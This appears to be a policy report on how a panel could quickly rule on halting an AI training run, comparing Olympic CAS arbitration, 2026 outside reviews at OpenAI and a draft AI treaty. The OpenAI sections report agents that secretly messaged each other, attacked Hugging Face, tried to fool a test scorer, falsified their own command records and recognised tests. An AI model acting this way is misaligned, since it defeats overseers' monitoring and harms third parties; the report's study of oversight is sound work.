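When a sports body suspends an athlete just before the Olympics, the event may be over before anyone can establish whether the suspension was justified. Since 1996, a temporary division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland, has quickly decided whether the athlete can compete in the meantime. A panel making an interim ruling on a halt would face much the same problem in deciding whether a training run can continue.

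### A list of arbitrators and a 24-hour limit

CAS's "ad hoc" division works as a roster. Under the rules in CAS's *Ad Hoc Division*, the court's governing council picks a special list of arbitrators before each Games and publishes it, so athletes and federations know in advance who might judge them. The arbitrators must be available at any time while the division is open. When an application arrives, the division's president chooses three of them, or sometimes one, to hear it. The parties cannot nominate anyone, as Chambers notes.

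The panel should decide within 24 hours of the application, though the president can extend the limit in exceptional cases. Other rules also save time. The parties must bring all their evidence and witnesses to one hearing, which the panel can call at very short notice or skip if it already knows enough. If someone fails to appear, the panel can go ahead without them. It can also announce its decision before giving reasons.

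A panel can order a party to produce documents and appoint an expert. But the arbitrators themselves must be lawyers, and 24 hours leaves little time to find a scientist. A roster for AI halts would need to include engineers from the start.

When a case is extremely urgent, the president or the panel can suspend a disputed decision before hearing from the other side. Under the rules, they consider whether the applicant needs the temporary order to avoid irreparable harm, how likely the applicant is to win the case, and whether the applicant's interests outweigh everyone else's.

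The panel can also refer all or part of a case to CAS's regular procedure and leave a temporary order in force in the meantime. The same arbitrators stay on the case, so they will know the file, but they may be reluctant to abandon their first view. The WTO's Appellate Body had the same concern about scientists judging criticism of their own assessment.

The parties must comply with a ruling at once, as they must with a construction board's decision. They have 30 days to challenge it in Switzerland's highest court, on limited grounds. CAS's rulings are easier to enforce than a panel's would be at a joint lab, because the organisers control who enters the arena and have usually agreed to accept the rulings.

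### Kamila Valieva at the Beijing Games

On 25 December 2021 the 15-year-old Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva gave a urine sample at her national championships. It contained trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. The Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) did not receive the result until February 2022, when Valieva was in Beijing and had already helped the Russian team to first place in the Olympic team event.

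RUSADA provisionally suspended Valieva on 8 February. Its disciplinary committee lifted the suspension the next day, at her request. On 11 February the International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, asked the CAS division to restore it, and so did the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and the International Olympic Committee (IOC), according to Leonidas Law Journal's *Landmark Judgements* (2022). Three arbitrators held a hearing by video on 13 February and dismissed all three applications on 14 February, as CAS (2022) announced. Valieva skated in the individual event that week and finished fourth.

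The panel took three days. A halt that long would cost a joint lab 21.6 million dollars if every chip sat idle. The panel could rule this quickly partly because it decided only whether Valieva should stay suspended until someone else decided whether she had broken the doping rules.

Axios' *Court releases full decision in Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva's appeal* (2022) reported that CAS published 41 pages of reasons on 17 February. CommBar Matters' *Court of Arbitration for Sport lifts suspension* summarises the panel's two alternative grounds. The first concerned the World Anti-Doping Code, which requires a provisional suspension after a positive test for this kind of drug. Athletes as young as Valieva are "protected persons" under the Code and face more lenient rules in some respects, but the rules on provisional suspensions do not mention them. The panel concluded that suspending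 a protected person was optional.

The second ground was that Valieva deserved temporary relief even if the suspension was mandatory. The panel reasoned that athletes have short careers, so keeping one out of a major event can do harm that no later ruling can repair.

WADA (2022) objected that the panel had apparently decided not to apply the Code's terms. It argued that a general rule covers protected persons unless it makes an exception for them. According to Sportlegis, the ISU had argued during the case that the panel should not borrow the three considerations for temporary orders.

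The ISU had a point, because almost any athlete suspended just before the Olympics can claim irreparable harm. The claim therefore does little to separate strong cases from weak ones. Valieva's rivals also faced losses that would be hard to repair, since a skater kept off the podium can't have that moment later.

In a dispute over a training run, the irreparable harm test would usually favour the halting state, which is another reason for a panel to set a minimum standard of evidence before it weighs possible harm.

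### Two years to a full ruling

The doping charge went first to RUSADA's committee and then to a new CAS panel under the regular procedure. The dates come from CAS (2024).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2022 | RUSADA's committee gives its decision |
| 24–26 January 2023 | RUSADA, the ISU and WADA receive the reasons |
| 22 February 2023 | CAS registers appeals by RUSADA, the ISU and WADA |
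| 18 April 2023 | CAS completes the panel |
| 27–29 September 2023 | First part of the hearing |
| 9–10 November 2023 | Second part of the hearing |
| 29 January 2024 | The panel gives its ruling |

The panel banned Valieva for four years and annulled her results since December 2021, according to Golden Skate. Its ruling came 714 days after the one that let her skate.

Forming the panel took 55 days, about a sixth of the time between the appeals and the ruling. Choosing the experts in the WTO's hormones dispute took a similar share of the time. A roster could have saved most of the 55 days, but the appeal would still have lasted more than nine months. The second panel heard the case over five days, whereas the Olympic panel held a single session six days after the positive test became known. The difference in hearing length roughly indicates how much less evidence the Olympic panel had.

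By 2024 nobody could fully undo the first ruling, because the ISU could remove Valieva's scores but couldn't rerun the competition. The IOC had put off the medal ceremony for the team event, and the American and Japanese skaters did not receive their medals until August 2024, two and a half years after they competed. Even the ruling of January 2024 did not settle the standings, because the Canadians challenged the ISU's re-ranking of the teams in *Canadian Olympic Committee et al. v. International Skating Union et al* at CAS.

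If a panel wrongly allowed a restart, the lab could delete the resulting model and return to a checkpoint saved before the restart, an advantage the Olympics don't have. This would undo the training, but not any theft of the model or attack by the model in the meantime.

The interim ruling may also have slowed the full ruling, because once Valieva had skated, no upcoming event required a quick decision. RUSADA's committee took ten months to decide the charge. States could avoid a similar delay by giving interim rulings an expiry date. If permission to restart lapsed after, say, 30 days, the states that wanted the run to continue would have reason to supply their evidence quickly. The halting state would then have reason to stall, so the panel would also need the power to extend its permission if that state caused the delay.

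### Time to a decision in Paris and Milano Cortina

The division registered 20 cases in 27 days at the Paris Games, according to the *2024 Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025) of the International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS), which governs the court. *Paris 2024* (Ross, Lebbon and Alderuccio, 2024) counts 19 matters. At the 2026 Winter Games, the division had nine arbitrators and received nine applications, none of which succeeded, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics*.

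| Applicant | Filed | Next dated step | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, Brazilian footballer | 5 August 2024 | Decision, 6 August | 1 |
| Aleksandr Bolshunov, Russian skier | 28 January 2026 | Decision, 29 January | 1 |
| Irish Luge Federation | 29 January 2026 | Decision, 31 January | 2 |
| Katie Uhlaender, American skeleton racer | 30 January 2026 | Hearing, 1 February | 2 |
| Rebecca Passler, Italian biathlete | 6 February 2026 | Hearing, 10 February | 4 |
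| Raimo Reinsalu, figure skating coach | 9 February 2026 | Hearing, 11 February | 2 |

*Arbitrations During the Paris Olympics*, by Milanovic and Kirtley, dates the decision on Marta's two-match suspension to the day of Brazil's semi-final. The arbitrator left the suspension in place. Four of the six cases took more than 24 hours, so extensions can't be very exceptional, but every applicant in the table had a hearing or a decision within four days.

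These cases were often easier to decide than a disputed halt would be. In four of the nine at Milano Cortina, the arbitrators found that they had no power to hear the dispute, usually because the dispute had begun too early. Passler, who had tested positive for a banned drug, challenged her provisional suspension, but after a hearing the panel held that Italy's anti-doping rules gave her no right to appeal to CAS at that stage. If a joint lab's founding agreement had a similar gap, members could lose several days finding out that their panel had no power to rule.

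Olympic panels also save time by leaving much of the judgment to the sports bodies. In February 2026 the British skeleton team challenged a ban on its new helmet, whose protruding rear was designed to improve aerodynamics. The panel put the burden on the team to prove that the helmet complied, and found the international federation's contrary view reasonable without deciding what the best equipment rule would be.

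Reinsalu's case is closer to a safety halt. A skater had accused him of prolonged abuse, which he denied, and the ISU's disciplinary commission provisionally suspended him on 7 February. The panel asked whether the accusation had enough initial support and whether the suspension had a legitimate aim and was proportionate. It said it did not have to decide whether the abuse had happened. It gave the ISU some discretion because the suspension was meant to prevent harm, and it upheld the suspension. The panel also considered the effect on the Lithuanian skater he was coaching, who would still have another accredited coach.

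This test would be workable for an interim ruling on a halt if the panel gave the halting state less discretion than the ISU had. The ISU had no obvious reason to want one coach out of the Games, whereas a halting state might have a company competing with the joint lab.

### Who appoints the arbitrators

ICAS has 22 members. International sports federations appoint six, national Olympic committees four and the IOC four. Those 14 choose another four to represent athletes' interests, and the resulting 18 choose the last four, who must be independent of the appointing bodies. Sports bodies, which are often parties to the disputes, therefore choose every member directly or indirectly. ICAS's president, John Coates, was also a vice-president of the IOC until the Paris Games.

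The Olympic movement supplied 7.5 million of ICAS's 24.2 million Swiss francs of revenue in 2024. This funding helps make the Olympic hearings free, which matters to athletes who may have little money, but it also means that one side's backers help pay for the court.

Courts have mostly accepted the arrangement. In 1993 the Swiss Federal Tribunal upheld a CAS award in the Gundel case, which Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *2024 PAW Sports Law and the Upcoming Olympics* (2024) cites as evidence that CAS awards are effective. The judges were also concerned about CAS's links with the IOC, which then funded the court and could change its statutes. Sports bodies created ICAS the following year to make CAS less dependent on the IOC. In 2018 a majority of the European Court of Human Rights found CAS sufficiently independent, despite the sports bodies' influence over appointments.

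CAS does not always side with the IOC, which lost the Valieva case along with WADA and the ISU. But critics still object to its rulings. In 2026 the IOC barred the Ukrainian skeleton racer Vladyslav Heraskevych from competing in a helmet that showed Ukrainian athletes killed in Russia's invasion, and a CAS arbitrator upheld his exclusion. The Inquisitor Magazine's *CAS ad hoc Division denies Heraskevych's application* (2026) complained that CAS had once again followed the IOC's wishes. The run of nine failed applications in 2026 isn't good evidence of bias, because so many failed on jurisdiction.

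The system for excluding arbitrators is at least quick. In the first Paris case, an arbitrator disclosed a possible concern at 18:20 on 18 July 2024, the day of the application. CAS wrote to the parties that evening and gave them until 14:00 the next day to object (CAS, 2024), but nobody did. Across all of CAS's work that year, parties challenged arbitrators 16 times and succeeded once. The arbitrators may have been well chosen, or challenges may be hard to win when the council that appointed the arbitrators also decides whether to remove them.

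The division's rules require arbitrators to be independent but include no nationality requirement. One of the three arbitrators in the Valieva case was American, even though the American team stood to move up to first place if she lost her results. The 12 arbitrators in Paris came from many countries, so the president could usually avoid appointing someone whose country had a stake in the case.

A joint lab with five member states would find that harder. If one state called a halt and the other four disputed it, excluding citizens of every state in the dispute would leave nobody from any of them. The roster would then need people from outside the project, and before the first dispute arose, the members would have to clear them to see model evidence.

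## Outside reviewers at AI companies in 2026

A joint lab recruiting outsiders for a roster could build on existing arrangements for outside review. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research each sent people into OpenAI for two separate reviews in the summer of 2026. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its models from inside the company.

These reviewers examine evidence, report their findings to the company and publish some of them, but none can rule on a halt, and the company decides whether to keep training. Their work is still the most direct evidence of how quickly outsiders can examine a frontier model and how much a company will show them.

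### Six days at OpenAI

In the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave messages for one another. Many of the agents joined the attack, which lasted until 13 July. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood investigate how the agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood started work on OpenAI's premises that evening. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

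The plan allowed for two days on site. In its first report to OpenAI, the team raised questions about how the company had compiled the data, and OpenAI invited it back for 5 and 6 August. In its second report, the team pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI then supplied a fuller set and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August. The team had its first findings within about a week of the agreement and finished its work on site in 18 days.

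METR's team had about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned, for its first two visits and about 1,300 for its third. METR says the extra visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly. For example, until the third visit the team thought that a word in the agents' messages was the name of a stage in one of their projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one organising much of the work. A panel that ruled twice might work in much the same way.

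The team could move quickly partly because others had done the groundwork. On 28 July METR had published a description of how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and six of the seven questions in the agreement closely followed it. METR and Redwood were also already at OpenAI, where each had one researcher from 21 July to 11 August for a pilot review of the company's monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Earlier in the year METR had examined several companies' most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

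OpenAI picked its ad hoc team from organisations it knew, much as a joint lab might pick one from a roster. The agreement still came 16 days after the attack ended, though OpenAI spent part of that time discovering that the attackers were its own agents, so the negotiation took less. States choosing reviewers in the middle of a dispute would probably be slower, because they would have to agree on the choice, while OpenAI needed nobody else's consent.

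### What the team could and could not see

Besides the transcripts, OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search the company's systems itself, but it could ask for more data and received it several times.

The team could not run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible security measure, but it prevented the team from testing whether the model would behave the same way again. A joint lab would need a way to lock a model down while keeping a copy that the panel could run.

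OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the team checked whether anything important was missing. It took 100 random messages and tried to find the action that had produced each one. METR concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, and that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of that activity. A panel could run the same check on any party's evidence within a few days. The check would miss agents that communicated elsewhere, and the team found a few that had.

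In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also tampered with the evidence by making the record show a different command from the one it ran. The cases the team found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The other panels in this comparison did not have this problem. A grower might exaggerate the need for methyl bromide, but the thing under review could not alter the evidence.

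The three people also had far too much material to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The team gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that the team took some time to catch, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Redwood's researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

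The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no clear case of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. A human reviewer with a similar connection to the case would have faced demands to recuse themselves. A panel could instead use another developer's model, if it could run that model on the lab's premises without sending the logs outside.

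METR took no payment from OpenAI, following its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. At the idle cost assumed earlier, a halt would cost that much in about 80 minutes. OpenAI also raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the third visit, which METR found very helpful. A panel on a disputed halt should have a right to the higher limit, since a lab's managers could otherwise slow the review by leaving the limit low.

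### The inquiry's scope and OpenAI's redactions

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

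Three people reached these useful findings in a short time. But the agreed scope excluded much of what a panel would need to know before allowing a restart. The team did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were also out of scope, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned RL run two days after the report appeared.

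METR itself had wanted a wider investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asked for outsiders to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's countermeasures would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

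OpenAI also had considerable control over the published text. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The team's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase some of the rest. METR stated at the top of its report that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check this statement, but METR would have embarrassed OpenAI by refusing to make it.

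METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It admitted that this worry had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions. Although METR was unpaid, it had reason to want another invitation, as members of a vaccine trial's monitoring board do. Reviewers with a legal right to enter the lab would have less reason to worry about losing access.

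### From a promise to four agreements

The Hugging Face inquiry began after the damage was done, but in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to have reviewers in place beforehand. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to hosting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same for his company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", which would let an evaluator see most of what an employee can see.

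On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They said that evaluators should have full editorial control, that no AI company should own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. Three days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and "clear escalation mechanisms", meaning an agreed route for raising a serious concern.

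OpenAI set out its own preferences on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company named four areas for testing and seven principles. One principle was that a company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is normal practice for security flaws, because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. In a dispute over a halt, the panel and the other member states would need to hear about the flaw at once, even if the public did not.

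On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that month that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. In its post on the November agreements, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described the accord as a promise of independent assessments of its safety controls.

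OpenAI named its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. The Hugging Face team was at work 16 days after the attack ended. A permanent arrangement can take longer to set up than a temporary one, but the delay matters little if no run is on hold pending the result.

The table gives the terms that thezvi quotes or reports.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
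|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second, broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; may not publish results about internal-only models |
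| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

These are short pilots on chosen subjects, so they fall short of a standing panel. If a dispute arose after Apollo's team had left, or over a run other than the one METR is studying, there might be nobody in place with permission to examine it. METR's assignment is also narrower than the one it proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

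Goodfire's position is the hardest to reconcile with the open letter. Its findings go first to the OpenAI staff who will use them to improve training, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement closely resembled contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal shows some independence, but a halting state would probably still object to a panel member that the lab had recently tried to buy.

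### Redactions and conversations with staff

Apollo has better terms for disclosing redactions than the reviewers in the summer pilot had. In the pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. CNA reported that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

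Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A WTO panel can go further and draw an inference against a state that withholds evidence.

OpenAI also decides which employees the assessors may approach. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo's rule is that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. This may be a reasonable protection against leaks, but an employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem is unlikely to report it through those managers.

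Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the outside researchers, who used company devices that never left the building.

One reason for such rules is the companies' fear, noted by CNA, that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. Members of a joint lab would have the same fear about reviewers from one another's countries, and a member might also want to withhold evidence from the panel for tactical reasons. If the lab had to give the panel access by default and argue for each exception, every refusal would at least leave a record. The conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" for assessors in OpenAI's protocols would also be worth copying.

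### The critics and the dismissals

Most of the criticism is that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

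According to thezvi, the larger gap was that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An auditor of the kind the White House accord describes might be expected to check this. A panel ruling on a halt would often need to check it too, since the state that called the halt might claim that the lab had skipped a required test.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Some critics give the company credit. Mowshowitz thought the four organisations were good choices and said nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

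The dispute became more serious because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's inquiry. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of improper information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were still haggling over small improvements in access that week, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from that commitment.

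The public accounts do not establish what the three shared, so it is unclear whether their dismissals were justified. Other employees may still conclude that talking to an assessor is risky, which matters because an engineer who watched a run go wrong may know things that are not in the logs. A joint lab could reduce the problem by letting staff approach the panel directly and forbidding anyone to punish them for it. Engineers seconded from a national government would need that government to promise the same.

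Anthropic made its promise before OpenAI did. At the start of October, Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Better access would help with independence, but even a fully independent panel would have to use existing tests.

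### What a few days of testing can show

The tests can be run in a few days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, carried out 122 test runs from 25 to 28 July 2026, and its reports followed on 4 and 5 August. The table compares this with the two summer reviews at OpenAI.

| Review | Work | First public report | Days from start to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test runs | 25–28 July | 4 August | 10 |
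| Hugging Face inquiry | 29 July–16 August | 26 August | 28 |
| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July–11 August | 22 October | 93 |

A panel could rule faster than these reviews because it could give its ruling before publishing anything. In the pilot review, 72 of the 93 days passed after the work had ended. But the three reviews answered different questions, and some questions are much easier to answer in a few days than others.

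Suppose that a state halts a run because it says the model disables its monitoring software. One confirmed example proves that the model can do this, and the panel may find one on the first day. To reject the claim, the panel has to show that the model doesn't do it, or does it so rarely that the risk is acceptable. If the model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, then over *n* runs:

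chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The next table applies this to a batch of 122 runs, the number AISI did in four days.

| How often the model misbehaves | Chance of seeing it in 122 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 run in 100 | 71% | 299 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 11% | about 3,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 1% | about 30,000 |

If all 122 runs were clean, the panel could be fairly confident that the model misbehaves in at most about 2.4% of runs like these. That might be enough if the worst result were a crashed program, but it would offer little reassurance if the lab planned to start tens of thousands of agents the next day.

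A halted lab has plenty of chips, which would speed up the runs. At AISI's pace of about 30 runs a day, 30,000 runs would take more than two and a half years, but a lab that ran thousands at once might finish in days. The panel would then have 30,000 transcripts to read. The Hugging Face team had only about 1,300 and still had to delegate much of the reading to unreliable AI agents.

The formula also assumes that the test resembles the situation the panel is worried about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found one another by accident and together did things that METR thought none of them could have done alone. A panel could test one agent at a time for months and never see this. It would have to test them in large groups, which is harder to think of before an incident.

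People who have the same test results may disagree about what they mean. In June 2026 METR estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. If a joint lab's rules required a halt above, say, 100 hours, the halting state and its opponents could each cite an estimate from the same tests.

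A standing panel has an advantage here because it can set the scoring rules before anyone knows which side they will favour. An ad hoc panel would have to choose a rule during the dispute, much as the methyl bromide committee had to judge requests before the parties had agreed on what "economically feasible" meant.

### Models that recognise a test

A test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety if the model knew it was being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes joint work with Apollo on models that pretend to share their developers' goals, warned that this awareness could distort results. A model might behave well because it expects someone to check, and behave differently otherwise.

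The July agents knew they were being tested and thought hard about how the scorer worked. They believed it would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, and at least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in altering the record. The agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had not turned on, which suggests that a model's beliefs about a test can strongly affect what reviewers see.

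Suppose a panel initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous fault. It uses a test that catches 90% of faulty models and never fails a sound one. If the model passes, the chance of a fault drops to about 2.4%. Now suppose half of faulty models recognise the test and behave well throughout. The test then catches only 45% of faulty models, and the chance of a fault after a pass is still about 12%. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the same models recognise it every time.

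If a model suspects it is being tested, that weakens a bad result much less than a good one. If it disables its monitoring software despite suspecting a test, the panel has still learned that it is able and willing to do so in some circumstances. A few days of testing can therefore support a halt more easily than refute one. States that want to restart the run will regard this as unfair, especially if the halting state's claim is too vague for any short test to disprove. The panel could ask the halting state to name the behaviour it fears and the conditions in which it expects that behaviour, which reviewers can then look for in days.

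Sometimes reviewers will not yet be able to reach a conclusion. In February 2026 Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. A panel ruling on a halt would also need to be free to decline, as TEAP's methyl bromide committee is through its "unable to assess" category. The panel's founding agreement would have to say whether the halt continues in that case.

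Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by reading records of ordinary work, where the model had less reason to suspect a test. During its four months at OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether models tried to subvert their developers during internal use, as well as how they behave in tests. METR can search the records of OpenAI's largest RL run. A joint lab's panel could start reading such records within hours of a halt if it had already been receiving them. But the records would cover only what the model had already had the chance to do, and the state that called the halt may be worried about what the model will learn to do next.

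## Draft AI treaties and official AI panels

OpenAI's embedded assessors can report what they find, but the company decides what happens next. Taking that decision away from a developer, or from a single state, would need an agreement between governments. No such agreement exists for AI, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with today's methods would kill everyone, have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text, with notes on the older treaties it draws on.

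The draft agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. A joint lab set up to train frontier models would therefore need an exemption for its first frontier run. The draft is still useful here because it covers who would settle a dispute about AI training, how fast, and with what evidence.

### From a complaint to the Executive Council

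Under the draft's dispute article, a state that suspects another of breaking the rules notifies that state, the treaty's Executive Council and the head of the treaty's technical body. The suspected state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. The Council shares any relevant information it holds. It may also ask the Coalition Technical Body, a standing organisation of experts, to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violating state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

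The Council has no deadline for any of this. At the 7.2 million dollars a day assumed earlier, the first five days would cost a joint lab 36 million dollars, and the cost after that would be unknown.

The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and it can act only if both agree. The dispute article has no recusal rule, so either country could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues defend the structure as realistic, since no AI treaty would work without both countries. But disputes between those two probably most need a neutral judge.

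The draft also lets states take "protective actions", including sabotage and airstrikes, as a last resort against a dangerous project. The deadlines are meant to be short enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting. Members of a joint lab are unlikely to attack their own data centre, but the host state might restart the chips without permission if the referee took too long.

### The technical body's power to pause a run

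Another article of the draft, which comes closer to a safety halt, would allow training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations under monitoring. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve a run in writing before it starts. The technical body gets supervised access to the code and data, and can ask for checkpoints during training. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe.

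The technical body would thus have most of the model evidence before a dispute began, which is a major argument for a standing panel. But it would also judge its own halt, as OpenAI did in 2026. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including pauses. So either country could stop a run from starting, but either could also overrule a pause once the run was under way. A worried minority in a joint lab would instead need the power to keep a pause in place.

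The two countries also control the technical body's leadership. The Council appoints the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and can end the term early. One government alone probably couldn't force a recall, because the Council acts by consensus, but a director-general who wanted a second term would need to stay on good terms with both governments.

The director-general can immediately change the size limits on training runs if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If a joint lab applied this rule to halts, opponents could end any halt by withholding approval for 30 days. With every chip idle, a halt of that length would cost $216 million.

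### What carries over to a joint lab

Disputes under a ban would often be about facts, such as whether a state secretly trained a model above the computation limit. Inspectors could look for undeclared chips and estimate how much computing they had done. Members of a joint lab would already know about the training run and would disagree about how dangerous it was. Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but chose limits on computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A joint lab's panel couldn't settle its dispute with a computation limit and would have to judge how dangerous the run was.

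A slow procedure would help a state that is secretly breaking a ban, because it could keep training while the Council deliberates. At a joint lab, delay may instead suit the halting state, which has already stopped the run.

The draft's rules on evidence transfer more easily. Reviewers would examine code and data at the training site and could not take storage devices away. Staff who reported violations would be legally protected from dismissal and prosecution, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from speaking to the technical body. A joint lab's engineers would then be freer to talk to reviewers than OpenAI's employees are.

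### The Chemical Weapons Convention's 12-hour vote

Scher and colleagues took much of their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. They cut the convention's limit for answering a request for clarification from ten days to five, and noted that even five might be too long for AI.

The ten days appear in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A state can put its question directly to another state or go through the convention's Executive Council, which has 24 hours to pass on the question and another 24 to pass on the answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can ask the director-general to set up a group of experts from the convention's technical staff or, if suitable staff aren't available, from elsewhere. The group writes a factual report, for which the article sets no deadline. If the doubt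 remains 60 days after the request, the state that raised it can ask for a special session of all members.

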